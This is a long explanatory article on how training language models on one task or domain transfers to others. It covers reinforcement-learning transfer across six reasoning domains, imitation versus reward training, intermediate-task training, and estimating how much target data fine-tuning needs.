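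Training on each of the other three tasks raised the Global-MMLU score by 2.6 to 3.1 points, but training on Global-MMLU barely improved the others. Global-MMLU had the fewest training examples, 193 compared with 270 for the others, which may have made it a weaker source. The gains on Global-MMLU could partly come from practice at choosing an answer letter, since ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag use the same format. But training on TruthfulQA, which involved no answer letters, still raised the score by 2.7 points.

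## Why do mathematics and code gain from other training more than logic and tables do?

In a 2025 experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on other domains produced, on average, 62% of the gain from in-domain training in mathematics and 45% in code, but only 10% in logic and 18% on tables. The usual explanation is that models already learn a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining, so almost any further training can bring those skills out, while logic puzzles and questions about tables need specific practice. Pretraining probably accounts for some of the difference. But the logic and table tests came from the same datasets as the in-domain training examples, which could produce a similar pattern whatever the model had learned before.

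### Learning from checked answers

Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a question instead of copying a written answer, and a program scores each attempt. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in code it runs the attempt against test cases. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

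A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts fail, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A model with an 8% chance of success on each attempt gets at least one of 16 right on about 74% of questions.

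### Six domains, each tested after training on the others

In this research, a domain is a family of tasks, such as mathematics or code, rather than the subject of a text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 questions with checkable answers. It covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation. In the simulation tasks, the model has to predict a short program's output or infer its input.

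For the transfer experiment, they drew 3,000 examples from each domain and trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one domain at a time. They evaluated each model on 13 tests covering all six domains. The table, calculated from their published scores, shows the gain in points from training on a domain's own data, the average gain from training on one of the other five domains, and the recovered share R.

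| Domain | Own data, 7B | Other domains, 7B | R, 7B | Own data, 32B | Other domains, 32B | R, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 10.6 | 0.62 | 27.9 | 24.4 | 0.87 |
| Code | 9.3 | 4.2 | 0.45 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 0.78 |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.70 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 1.12 |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 11.6 | 3.1 | 0.27 |
| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 0.18 | 22.3 | 9.4 | 0.42 |

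The values for science are unreliable because its only test had 200 questions, so the 7B model's gain of 3.7 points from science data amounts to about seven questions. For every run, Cheng and colleagues also kept the version of the model with the best average over all 13 tests, which may not be the best version for any one domain.

Training on other domains improved the 7B model by as many points on tables as on code. R is much lower for tables because training on tables helped so much. The 32B model gained more points on code than on tables, but its R for tables was more than twice the 7B model's. So tables need their own data mainly because that data adds a lot, and less because other data is useless.

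The gains also differ widely between sources, which the averages don't show. Science data raised the 7B model's mathematics score by 16.5 points, almost as much as mathematics data did, while logic data raised it by only 5.8. Simulation data was the most useful outside source for logic, science and tables, but performance on simulation improved little with data from any of the other tasks. The experiment with scientific papers found the same kind of asymmetry between question types.

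Cheng and colleagues report that, even within mathematics and code, training on other domains helped much less on harder tests. The 7B model gained an average of 6.9 points from other domains on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 13.7 on the easier MATH500. But mathematics training also helped less on AIME24, so R is 0.59 there, compared with 0.78 on MATH500 and 0.52 on AMC, another competition. The difference is clearer in code, where R is only 0.25 on LiveCodeBench, which uses recent contest problems, compared with 0.42 on HumanEval and 0.68 on MBPP, two sets of basic programming exercises.

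### The explanation from pretraining

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining and much less logic, simulation and table reasoning. On this view, the model already has the skills for the familiar domains but often fails to use them. Training on almost any domain helps it use those skills by teaching it to reason before answering and to finish with a definite answer. These habits help little in an unfamiliar domain, because the model lacks the necessary skills and can learn them only by training in that domain.

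There is good evidence that the model has unused mathematical skill. Before training, the 32B model scored 46.9 on MATH500, while the 7B model scored 57.0. The larger model almost certainly has more mathematical skill, so something else must have lowered its score. After training on any of the six domains, the 32B model scored at least 74. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which random or even wrong rewards improved mathematical reasoning. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, but they can change how a model answers.

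This also fits Sun and Dredze's finding, described earlier, that further pretraining could teach a model something useful that showed in its scores only after fine-tuning.

To test whether the model lacked the skill in other domains, Cheng and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

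pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. If an untrained model catches up with a trained one when both have many attempts, training has probably only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

On AIME24, the 7B base model caught up with Guru-7B, a model trained on the whole collection, at 64 attempts. On Zebra puzzles, where the model uses a list of clues to work out who owns what, the trained models stayed ahead. The explanation predicts both results. But the 32B base model never caught up on AIME24, so by the same standard reinforcement learning taught the larger model some new mathematics. The results also vary with the sampling settings, so Cheng and colleagues advise interpreting them cautiously.

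It is less clear what it means for practice to teach a missing skill. An article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work, makes the strong claim that reinforcement learning "genuinely teaches new reasoning skills" in underrepresented domains (*What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*). But the model never sees a worked solution in this kind of training, and it learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. The new skill must therefore develop from occasional or partial successes.

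Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit in *Can One Domain Help Others?* when they trained a 7B model on difficult logic grids. Training collapsed when they rewarded only completely correct grids, because the model almost never produced one. The model improved when the reward was the share of cells it filled in correctly.

Other training can also teach a procedure instead of bringing out knowledge. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models only on mathematics problems, which the models could solve by writing and running Python code. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model averaged 53.2 on three tests of science and theorem questions, while an untrained model averaged 44.7 without the code tool and 38.7 with it. The untrained model evidently used the tool badly, and what the trained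 model learned about using it in mathematics also worked in subjects such as physics and biology. Without a model trained on science questions for comparison, we can't tell what share of the possible gain this was.

### Same domain or same dataset?

The domains differ in how closely their training data matches their tests. The table training data and the table tests both come from HiTab and MultiHiertt. The simulation examples and the simulation test both come from CodeI/O, and all three logic tests use puzzle types from the training set. By contrast, the science training questions and the science test come from different collections, and the code training data doesn't include HumanEval or MBPP. So a model trained on tables, unlike one trained on science, learns the conventions of the datasets it is tested on.

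LiveCodeBench fits this alternative explanation well. It is the only one of the three code tests whose earlier problems are in the training data, and it has the lowest R. Mathematics fits less well, because its training data includes past AIME and AMC problems, yet training on other domains still produced more than half of the in-domain gain on both tests.

Tests from datasets that Guru doesn't include are a better check. Cheng and colleagues ran several on the models trained on the full Guru collection and on two other families of Qwen2.5 models, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, which were trained mainly on mathematics. For those two families, the table gives only the better score.

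| Test | Dataset in Guru's training data? | Guru-7B | Best mathematics model, 7B | Guru-32B | Best mathematics model, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tables** | | | | | |
| HiTab | yes | 74.2 | 54.1 | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiHiertt | yes | 44.9 | 38.1 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| FinQA | no | 34.7 | 37.6 | 46.1 | 45.4 |
| **Simulation** | | | | | |
| CodeI/O | yes | 15.6 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| CruxEval, inputs | no | 61.7 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 72.6 |
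| CruxEval, outputs | no | 71.3 | 65.9 | 88.8 | 82.4 |

Guru's advantage on tables nearly disappears on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. At 7 billion parameters, the mathematics model did better, even though Guru-7B had trained on thousands of other questions about tables. On simulation tasks, the results are mixed at 7 billion parameters, but Guru-32B was clearly ahead on both CruxEval tests. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than the subject matter of their training data, but it suggests that much of what Guru-7B gained from table data was specific to the two table datasets.

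Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on each of five datasets separately. DeepScaleR is a general mathematics collection. In CountDown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In Knights and Knaves, it works out who is lying. The table shows scores for the base model, and the last row shows the instruction-tuned version without this training.

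| Training | MATH500 | CountDown | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and Knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 1.1 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 76.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| CountDown | 67.2 | 76.6 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Code | 50.8 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Knights and Knaves | 68.4 | 19.4 | 60.4 | 51.8 | 94.3 | 30.7 |
| Logic grids | 69.0 | 7.4 | 74.4 | 61.6 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
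| None, instruction-tuned | 69.0 | 24.4 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |

Knights and Knaves needed its own training data, since even training on another kind of logic puzzle slightly lowered its score. CountDown also needed its own data, although it is an arithmetic task. Training on the general mathematics problems in DeepScaleR lowered the CountDown score from 1.1 to zero, while training on Knights and Knaves raised it to 19.4. If familiarity with a whole domain explained transfer, general mathematics should have helped CountDown more.

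Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics training helps with puzzles and hurts coding. Training the base model on DeepScaleR raised its average puzzle score from 9.1 to 24.1 and lowered its average coding score from 67.5 to 60.6. But the coding average combines a rise of 12 points on HumanEval with a fall of 26 on MBPP. Training on CountDown lowered both coding scores, by an average of 38 points, but it lowered the instruction-tuned model's coding average by only 2. A drop that depends so heavily on the starting model is unlikely to reflect a basic conflict between arithmetic and programming.

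Code training also affected the two versions differently. It lowered the base model's scores on MATH500, CountDown, and Knights and Knaves, but raised the instruction-tuned model's scores from 69.0 to 72.0 on MATH500 and from 10.1 to 17.6 on Knights and Knaves. The instruction-tuned model lost 1.8 points on CountDown. Li and colleagues examined the base model's outputs and found that the rigid structure of the code data had made its answers to other questions inconsistently formatted and hard to extract.

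### Answer format and difficulty

Format also explains most of the apparent progress on Zebra puzzles in the table above. Before any reinforcement learning, the base model scored 0.3 and the instruction-tuned model scored 31.5. Training the base model on code raised its score to 31.2. Programming exercises are unlikely to have taught it that much about logic grids, so they probably taught it to give answers that the scoring program could read.

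To guard against this problem, Cheng and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy stopped rising, used the same system prompt throughout, and checked that the 32B model, which follows instructions better, showed the same pattern. Shared answer formats don't explain their results well either. Mathematics, science and table questions all required the final answer in a box, yet performance on tables gained least from training on science and mathematics and most from training on simulation, which used a different answer format.

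Their Zebra scores are suspicious, however, because the 7B base model and the models trained on mathematics, code, science and tables all scored 4.1. If the models had a partial skill at these puzzles, the four kinds of training would probably have changed it by different amounts. It is more likely that all five models failed to fill in the answer grid, in which case the low R for logic partly measures format after all.

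Reinforcement learning doesn't make a model robust to changes in the prompt. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model on Knights and Knaves with a fixed template, the standard text placed around each question. The trained model scored 73.2 on MATH500 with the same template but 1.8 with Qwen's usual template. Before training, it had scored 69.0 with the original template. A study that tested the trained model only with Qwen's usual template would have reported severe negative transfer from logic to mathematics.

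In the Guru results, harder target tasks didn't consistently gain less from other domains. The untrained 7B model scored 49.0 on HiTab and 5.0 on AIME24, yet R was only 0.15 for HiTab, compared with 0.59 for AIME24.

The difficulty of the source data may matter more. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model on unfiltered mathematics problems, its HumanEval score rose from 72.6 to 82.3. When they used only the harder problems, it scored 73.1. But the harder problems did raise its AIME24 score, from 15.8 to 21.7. The main transfer experiment drew its mathematics examples from this harder set, so its results may understate how much ordinary mathematics problems help with basic programming.

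### Would other models show the same pattern?

All the transfer results so far in this section come from Qwen models, which limits what they can show about pretraining. Cheng and colleagues note that the surprising gains from random rewards and similar methods are often strong in Qwen and much weaker in other model families. If Qwen was pretrained on an unusual amount of mathematics, a model pretrained on less should gain less in mathematics from training on other domains. Repeating the six-domain experiment on such a model would be a good test of this explanation.

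Cheng and colleagues also did not measure how much of each domain was in Qwen's pretraining data. They inferred it from the kind of task, and some of their classifications are debatable. Simulation uses Python programs, which are common in pretraining data, and they describe tables as ubiquitous. The particular exercises may still be rare, such as tracing a program by hand or combining figures from several tables. But if poor transfer is the main evidence that an exercise was rare, the explanation is circular.

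In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining directly in small models. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources, then gave them all the same instruction tuning. For each of 20 benchmarks, they measured how well scores before tuning predicted scores after it. The average correlation across mixtures was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones. So what a model learns in pretraining only partly determines how well it performs after training on other tasks.

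The relationship was strongest for science and commonsense questions. It was weak for some tests of language understanding, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Fan and colleagues didn't test mathematics, programming, logic puzzles or tables, and their correlations use final scores rather than gains. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of logic puzzles in the pretraining data would come much closer to settling the question.

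### Does rewarding answers transfer better than imitating them?

Part of the uneven transfer might come from imitation, since most of the experiments in earlier sections used supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written answers. Imitation can't be the whole cause, because the Guru models learned from rewards and still gained unevenly.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 examples. For imitation, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and they kept those with the right final answer. One version used the long reasoning that Qwen3-32B writes in its thinking mode, and the other used its ordinary solutions. For reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B-Base wrote its own attempts and received a reward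 for right answers.

The table averages four tests in each group. "Other reasoning" covers science, code, planning and medical questions, and "non-reasoning" covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

| Tests | Before training | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, ordinary solutions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
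| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reward-trained model on other reasoning and 45.2 for imitation of ordinary solutions, but the individual scores average 51.0 and 44.1.)

On non-reasoning tasks, imitation badly hurt performance, while reward training improved it. On other reasoning tasks, excluding one planning test, long-reasoning imitation gained an average of 0.9 points and reward training gained 9.5. Including that test makes the gap look small because all three kinds of training raised the planning score from 10.7 to between 65 and 70, which suggests that the base model had trouble giving a usable answer. In programming, imitation lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reward training raised it to 40.6.

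Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained with rewards generally transferred better. They gave each model a transferability index, which divides the model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. Like R, the index becomes misleading when its denominator is small. In the controlled experiment, imitating ordinary solutions produced an index of 742 for other reasoning, against 80 for reward training, mainly because imitation improved mathematics so little.

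Imitation changed the model's wording much more than reward training did. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained to imitate long reasoning ranked 158 tokens higher or lower as likely next tokens than the original model did, compared with 14 for the reward-trained model. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", from the style of the mathematics solutions. Some of the harm is therefore probably format specialisation, in which the model reasons at length about requests that don't need it.

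Huan and colleagues' comparison changes both the training method and the source of the text, because one model imitated another model's text and the other learned from its own through reinforcement learning. In their work on forgetting, Shi and colleagues found that training on general instructions protected a model's abilities better when the answers came from the model itself than when they came from a dataset. A model that imitated its own correct solutions might therefore get much of the same advantage without reinforcement learning, but Huan and colleagues didn't test this.

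*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and widely cited comparison, used a model outside the Qwen family but tested changed rules instead of new tasks. It trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to reach the number 24 by arithmetic on four playing cards and to navigate city streets. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and the model gave absolute directions such as "north". In the tests below, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the directions were relative, such as "left".

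| Task under the new rule | Before | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Imitation hurt in all four cases, and reward training helped. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 in navigation is so steep that the model probably kept using compass directions when the prompt asked for relative ones. That would again be format specialisation rather than a loss of spatial skill. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked only after a first stage of imitation had stabilised the output format. Their reward-trained model could revise its answers after feedback from the scoring program, so the two conditions differed in more than the type of training signal.

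Later work suggests that the gap depends partly on the data and settings used for imitation. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, treats the gap as a problem with the training data and proposes filtering the examples to improve generalisation. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

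Training settings probably matter too. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate long reasoning lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 69.2 to 42.3. But Joshi and colleagues showed that gentler settings can greatly reduce forgetting, so some of that drop may come from the settings used.

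## What do other tasks add once some in-task data exists?

Other tasks can help when added to in-task data even if they are a poor replacement for it. In a 2025 study of tasks that require selecting passages from a text, training only on other tasks lowered a model's average score from 37.4 to 28.6, but adding other tasks to in-task examples raised the score on all three tasks that had training data. The benefit usually shrinks as the in-task data grows, and it can disappear when a model trains on the source tasks first and the target task afterwards. In an *ArgBench* experiment that used this order, the model did worse on all five target tasks than with in-task training alone.

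### Ways to combine the data

In joint training, a model learns the target and source tasks from one mixed dataset. In intermediate-task training, it learns the source tasks first and then the target. A developer can also take an existing model that was instruction-tuned on many tasks and fine-tune it only on the target. Most recent experiments start from such a model, so further source tasks help only if they add to what it learned from the earlier ones.

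The recovered share R measures how well source tasks do without in-task data, so it doesn't apply here. A simple difference is more useful:

added value = S_both − S_target

S_both is the score after training on both the source tasks and the target task. A set of source tasks can have a negative R and still have a positive added value.

### Selecting passages from a text

In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) collected six tasks in which a model copies out the parts of a text that match an instruction. The three tasks with training sets involve selecting the sentences in a news article that concern a given aspect of the story, the sentences in medical abstracts that support or refute a claim, and the evidence behind a debater's argument. The researchers trained an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on each task's own data, on the other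 tasks' data, and on all of it combined, and scored each task with its original metric.

| Target | In-task examples | Zero-shot | Other tasks only | Own data only | Both | R | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 160 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 0.41 | +1.7 |
| Medical evidence | 687 | 47.5 | 25.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 | −1.17 | +4.0 |
| Debate evidence | 1,000 | 42.4 | 29.1 | 63.5 | 64.1 | −0.63 | +0.6 |

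Two of the three gains from adding other tasks to the in-task data were statistically significant. The medical evidence task gained the most, although it had lost the most when the other tasks were the only training data.

Amar and colleagues think that training on a few specific tasks steers the model towards those uses. Their figures suggest one way this could happen. Across all six tasks, training only on other tasks raised recall from 50.5 to 61.9 but cut precision from 44.0 to 24.0, so the model selected too much text. The right answer covers about 37% of the text in the debate data and 15% in the medical data. In 37% of the medical cases, the right answer is to select nothing, which a model trained only on debates and news has never seen.

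Two of the tasks without training data fit this explanation. The score rose from 36.6 to 41.9 on picking out the main points of several news articles, where the answer covers about 23% of the text. It fell from 27.3 to 10.2 on finding evidence for a single statement, where the answer covers about 1.5%.

If this is right, the model can learn from a few hundred in-task examples how much to select, and then use what it learned from the other tasks about finding relevant passages. In joint training on hate speech data, EDOS similarly helped with AMI18 B only when the model also had AMI18's own examples.

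Some of the benefit of adding other tasks may come from longer training. For the news task, the combined set had 1,847 examples instead of 160, and the model went through each set three times. Amar and colleagues don't report a run on the 160 examples alone with as many training steps as the combined set received.

They also tried a much broader source, a synthetic dataset of 12,490 examples. GPT-4 wrote instructions for seven kinds of text, from hotel reviews to computer code, and three large models selected the matching passages. The annotation cost about $550. When the reference answer included everything any of the three models selected, training on this dataset alone raised the six-task average from 37.4 to 39.5. As a supplement, it added 2.1 points on news, 6.1 on medical evidence and 0.2 on debates. The gains may not be due entirely to the variety of the data, because the larger models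 may have passed on some of their own ability.

In-task data still made the largest difference. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 32.8, 58.6 and 39.0 on the three tasks, well below the much smaller Llama trained on each task's own data.

### Learning an argumentation skill first

Ajjour and colleagues tested intermediate-task training with Mistral-22b, the best model in their main experiment. They first trained it on all the tasks of one argumentation skill for five epochs (passes through the data), then on the target task. The table compares the results with those of in-task training alone, using the same metrics as before.

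| Target | In-task training alone | Mining first | Perspective first | Quality first | Reasoning first | Generation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit segmentation | 0.270 | 0.194 | 0.183 | 0.118 | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Argument similarity | 0.636 | 0.479 | 0.598 | 0.541 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| Argument rating | 0.554 | 0.552 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.534 | 0.544 |
| Ad hominem detection | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.893 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
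| Counterarguments | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.799 |
| **Average** | 0.639 | 0.587 | 0.603 | 0.580 | 0.565 | 0.566 |

Training first on the target task's own skill worked best for unit segmentation, similarity and ad hominem detection. Training first on argument mining worked best for rating and counterarguments, and Ajjour and colleagues conclude that practice at extracting arguments matters for both. But on counterarguments, argument mining only narrowly beat quality assessment (0.803 to 0.801), and each score comes from a single run. The choice of skill clearly mattered only for unit segmentation and similarity.

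In ad hominem detection and rating, the best two-stage result was within 0.003 of in-task training, a difference that could easily be chance. The losses on unit segmentation are much less likely to be chance. Mistral scored between 0.058 and 0.118 after training on quality, reasoning or generation and then on unit segmentation itself, but 0.167 after training only on other tasks. Irrelevant source tasks alone would be unlikely to make a model worse at a task after it has trained on that task's own data, so something probably went wrong in the training.

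The training settings are one possible cause, because Ajjour and colleagues reused them from their earlier experiments. They took the learning rate for the skill stage from the runs on all other tasks, which used a much broader mixture. Five epochs at that rate on a narrower set of tasks may have made the model too specialized in those tasks.

Early stopping may also have ended the second stage too soon. Training stops when the loss fails to improve by a set threshold several times in a row. For unit segmentation the threshold was 0.005, fifty times the value for ad hominem detection and counterarguments. A model already trained on related tasks may improve in smaller steps, so training could stop before it has learned the target task. Ajjour and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment with new settings, so this remains a guess. It also wouldn't explain the drop in performance on counterarguments,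 where the threshold was low.

The form of the output probably had some effect too. For unit segmentation, the best preparation was argument mining, which includes other segmentation tasks, and the worst was generation, which involves writing new text.

These results don't show that joint training is better than training in sequence, because the passage-selection study used different tasks and a different model. Joint training plausibly has an advantage because the model trains on target examples throughout, which gives it less opportunity to fit itself to another task. Joint training also did well in two other experiments. The combined HIPPO model beat separately trained models on average, and merging specialist customer-support models worked less well than training one model on all their tasks.

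### Earlier work on intermediate tasks

Intermediate-task training had mixed results from early on. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (2018) tried four intermediate tasks with BERT, GPT and ELMo. When target data was scarce, some pairs of tasks gained up to 10 points. The extra stage also made training on small datasets more stable.

*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. It pairs eleven intermediate tasks with ten target tasks and averages three runs for each pair. The table gives the score without an intermediate task, then the largest gain and the largest loss from adding one.

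| Target | Training examples | Score without | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (inference) | 250 | 99.1 | −0.4 | −31.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 400 | 86.0 | +8.7 | −20.7 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 554 | 67.3 | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| RTE (inference) | 2,490 | 83.5 | +5.1 | −18.2 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 5,100 | 47.4 | +10.1 | −10.6 |
| WiC (word senses) | 5,428 | 70.5 | +2.5 | −6.4 |
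| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 9,427 | 86.6 | +1.4 | −10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 74.0 | +0.4 | −12.0 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense) | 25,588 | 81.9 | 0.0 | −9.1 |
| ReCoRD (news) | 100,730 | 86.0 | +0.2 | −12.4 |

Every target with fewer than 6,000 examples gained at least 2.5 points from its best intermediate task, except CB, where the model had almost no room to improve. No target with more than 9,000 examples gained more than 1.4 points. The best changes are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of eleven results on the same validation data.

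A bad intermediate task could lower performance whatever the size of the target dataset. Averaged over the ten targets, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.6 points for CosmosQA to a loss of 9.9 for a grammatical tagging task. The size of the intermediate dataset did not predict its effect. QQP, a paraphrase dataset with about 364,000 examples, lowered the average by 7.1 points, while CosmosQA raised it with only about 26,000.

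Some of the largest performance losses came from runs that ended at chance. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also suspected forgetting, because performance on the target tasks correlated closely with performance on tests that resemble RoBERTa's pretraining. An intermediate task may therefore hurt mainly by erasing something the model had already learned, and this could have happened to Mistral too.

Cross-lingual experiments also suggest that intermediate-task training helps most when data is scarce. In *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too* (2020), no intermediate task improved every target task, but all of them improved two sentence-retrieval tasks that had no training data of their own.

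### How much target data does instruction tuning save?

In *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023) measured how the benefit of earlier training changes with the amount of target data. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct, the instruction-tuned T5, on different numbers of examples from each of the 119 test tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and fine-tuned the original T5 for comparison. In some runs they trained a separate model for each task, and in others they trained one model on all 119. Scores are ROUGE-L.

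| Examples per target task | Tk-Instruct, separate models | T5, separate models | Tk-Instruct, one model | T5, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.30 | | 54.30 | |
| 100 | 65.93 | | 66.78 | |
| 200 | 68.34 | | 70.40 | |
| 1,000 | 71.71 | 68.91 | 73.14 | 68.10 |
| All (about 3,150 on average) | 72.04 | 70.99 | 74.68 | |

When each task had its own model, Tk-Instruct led T5 by 2.8 points at 1,000 examples per task and by 1.1 points when both used all the data. Tk-Instruct trained on 1,000 examples per task, about a quarter of the data, slightly outperformed T5 trained on all of it. A single Tk-Instruct model trained on 200 examples of every task came within 0.6 points of the separate T5 models trained on all the data. That single model also benefited from joint training on the 119 tasks, so a developer with only one target task shouldn't expect the same reduction in data.

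Tk-Instruct also had an advantage in its prompts, which included a definition of the task and two solved examples, while T5 saw only inputs and answers. Gupta and colleagues trained another T5 on the source tasks without instructions, then on 200 examples of each target task. With separate models, it scored 64.29, about 4 points below Tk-Instruct with the same amount of data. They didn't train the original T5 on 200 examples, so we can't tell how much the source tasks contributed without instructions.

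The first target examples helped by far the most. With separate models, 100 examples per task produced about two thirds of the gain that Tk-Instruct got from all the data, and 1,000 produced 98% of it. The model scored 54.30 after training on the source tasks alone, so T5 must pass that score with fewer than 1,000 in-task examples.

The benefit also varied by type of task, including between two kinds of generation. Comparing the best scores of separate models, Tk-Instruct beat T5 by 6.2 points on turning data into text but trailed it by 3.8 on writing titles. (The paper reports a drop of 23 points on titles for the joint model, but the joint baseline's title score is so far above that of the separate T5 models that the columns are probably mislabelled.)

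### Estimating the number of examples in advance

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 50 to 5,000 examples from each of 30 tasks, mostly classification and question answering. Some tasks improved sharply with 50 examples, while others barely improved until the model had many more. Most levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The zero-shot score didn't predict which tasks would improve quickly.

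Their method for predicting the curve needs 32 labelled examples and no fine-tuning on the target. It computes the gradient for each example, which is the direction in which training on that example would push the weights. If the gradients point in similar directions, each example teaches the model something that helps with the others, so fewer should be enough. Je and Raffel take the 32 examples from the tenth of inputs on which the model is least confident and use the median cosine similarity between pairs of gradients. For this model:

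predicted area = 0.310 + 0.545 × similarity

share of the possible gain = xᵖ, where p = (1 − area) / area

The area is the average height of the learning curve, where x is the number of examples on a logarithmic scale that reaches 1 at 5,000. The share is 0 at the zero-shot score and 1 at the human level or the best observed score, whichever is higher.

The average similarity across the 30 tasks was 0.21, which gives an area of 0.42 and a p of 1.36. If the scale starts at one example, a task with that similarity reaches half of its possible gain with about 165 examples and 90% with about 2,650.

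The same curve can be used to convert a recovered share roughly into a number of target examples. Source tasks with an R of 0.3 would be worth about 33 examples, and those with an R of 0.7 about 700. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because Je and Raffel didn't train on source tasks and they define the full gain differently. The predicted area was also off by an average of 0.086, and an error of that size could move the estimate of 165 examples anywhere from about 60 to 390.

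Even so, the method can save a lot of labelling. When the target was 90% of human-level performance, labelling 5,000 examples from the start wasted an average of 2,602 labels. Adding labels in small batches wasted none but took five extra training runs. Using the method's prediction wasted 701 labels and took one extra run. Each model family needs its own coefficients, and the prediction fails on very broad tasks such as MMLU, where the model was still below 75% of human performance after 10,000 examples.

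### Choosing with 0, 50 or 2,000 examples

If the hospital that wants to sort incident reports by cause has no sorted reports yet, it should start from an instruction-tuned model and a prompt that defines each cause. Training on a few convenient datasets would be risky, since it lowered the passage-selecting Llama's score by almost nine points on average. The broad synthetic dataset was safer but added only about two points. Training on 100 sorted reports would probably help more, as 100 examples per task raised Tk-Instruct's score by 11.6 points. The hospital needs some sorted reports anyway to tell which model works best.

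With 50 sorted reports, joint training with related tasks is worth trying. The closest case is the news task with 160 examples, where other tasks added 1.7 points and the synthetic data added 2.1. Using a single intermediate task is riskier. On COPA, which has 400 examples, the effect ranged from +8.7 to −20.7 depending on the task chosen. The hospital would also struggle to measure a two-point difference. If it kept 20 reports for testing, each would account for five points of accuracy. It could use 32 of its reports to estimate how many more it needs, provided it picked them from those the model was least confident about.

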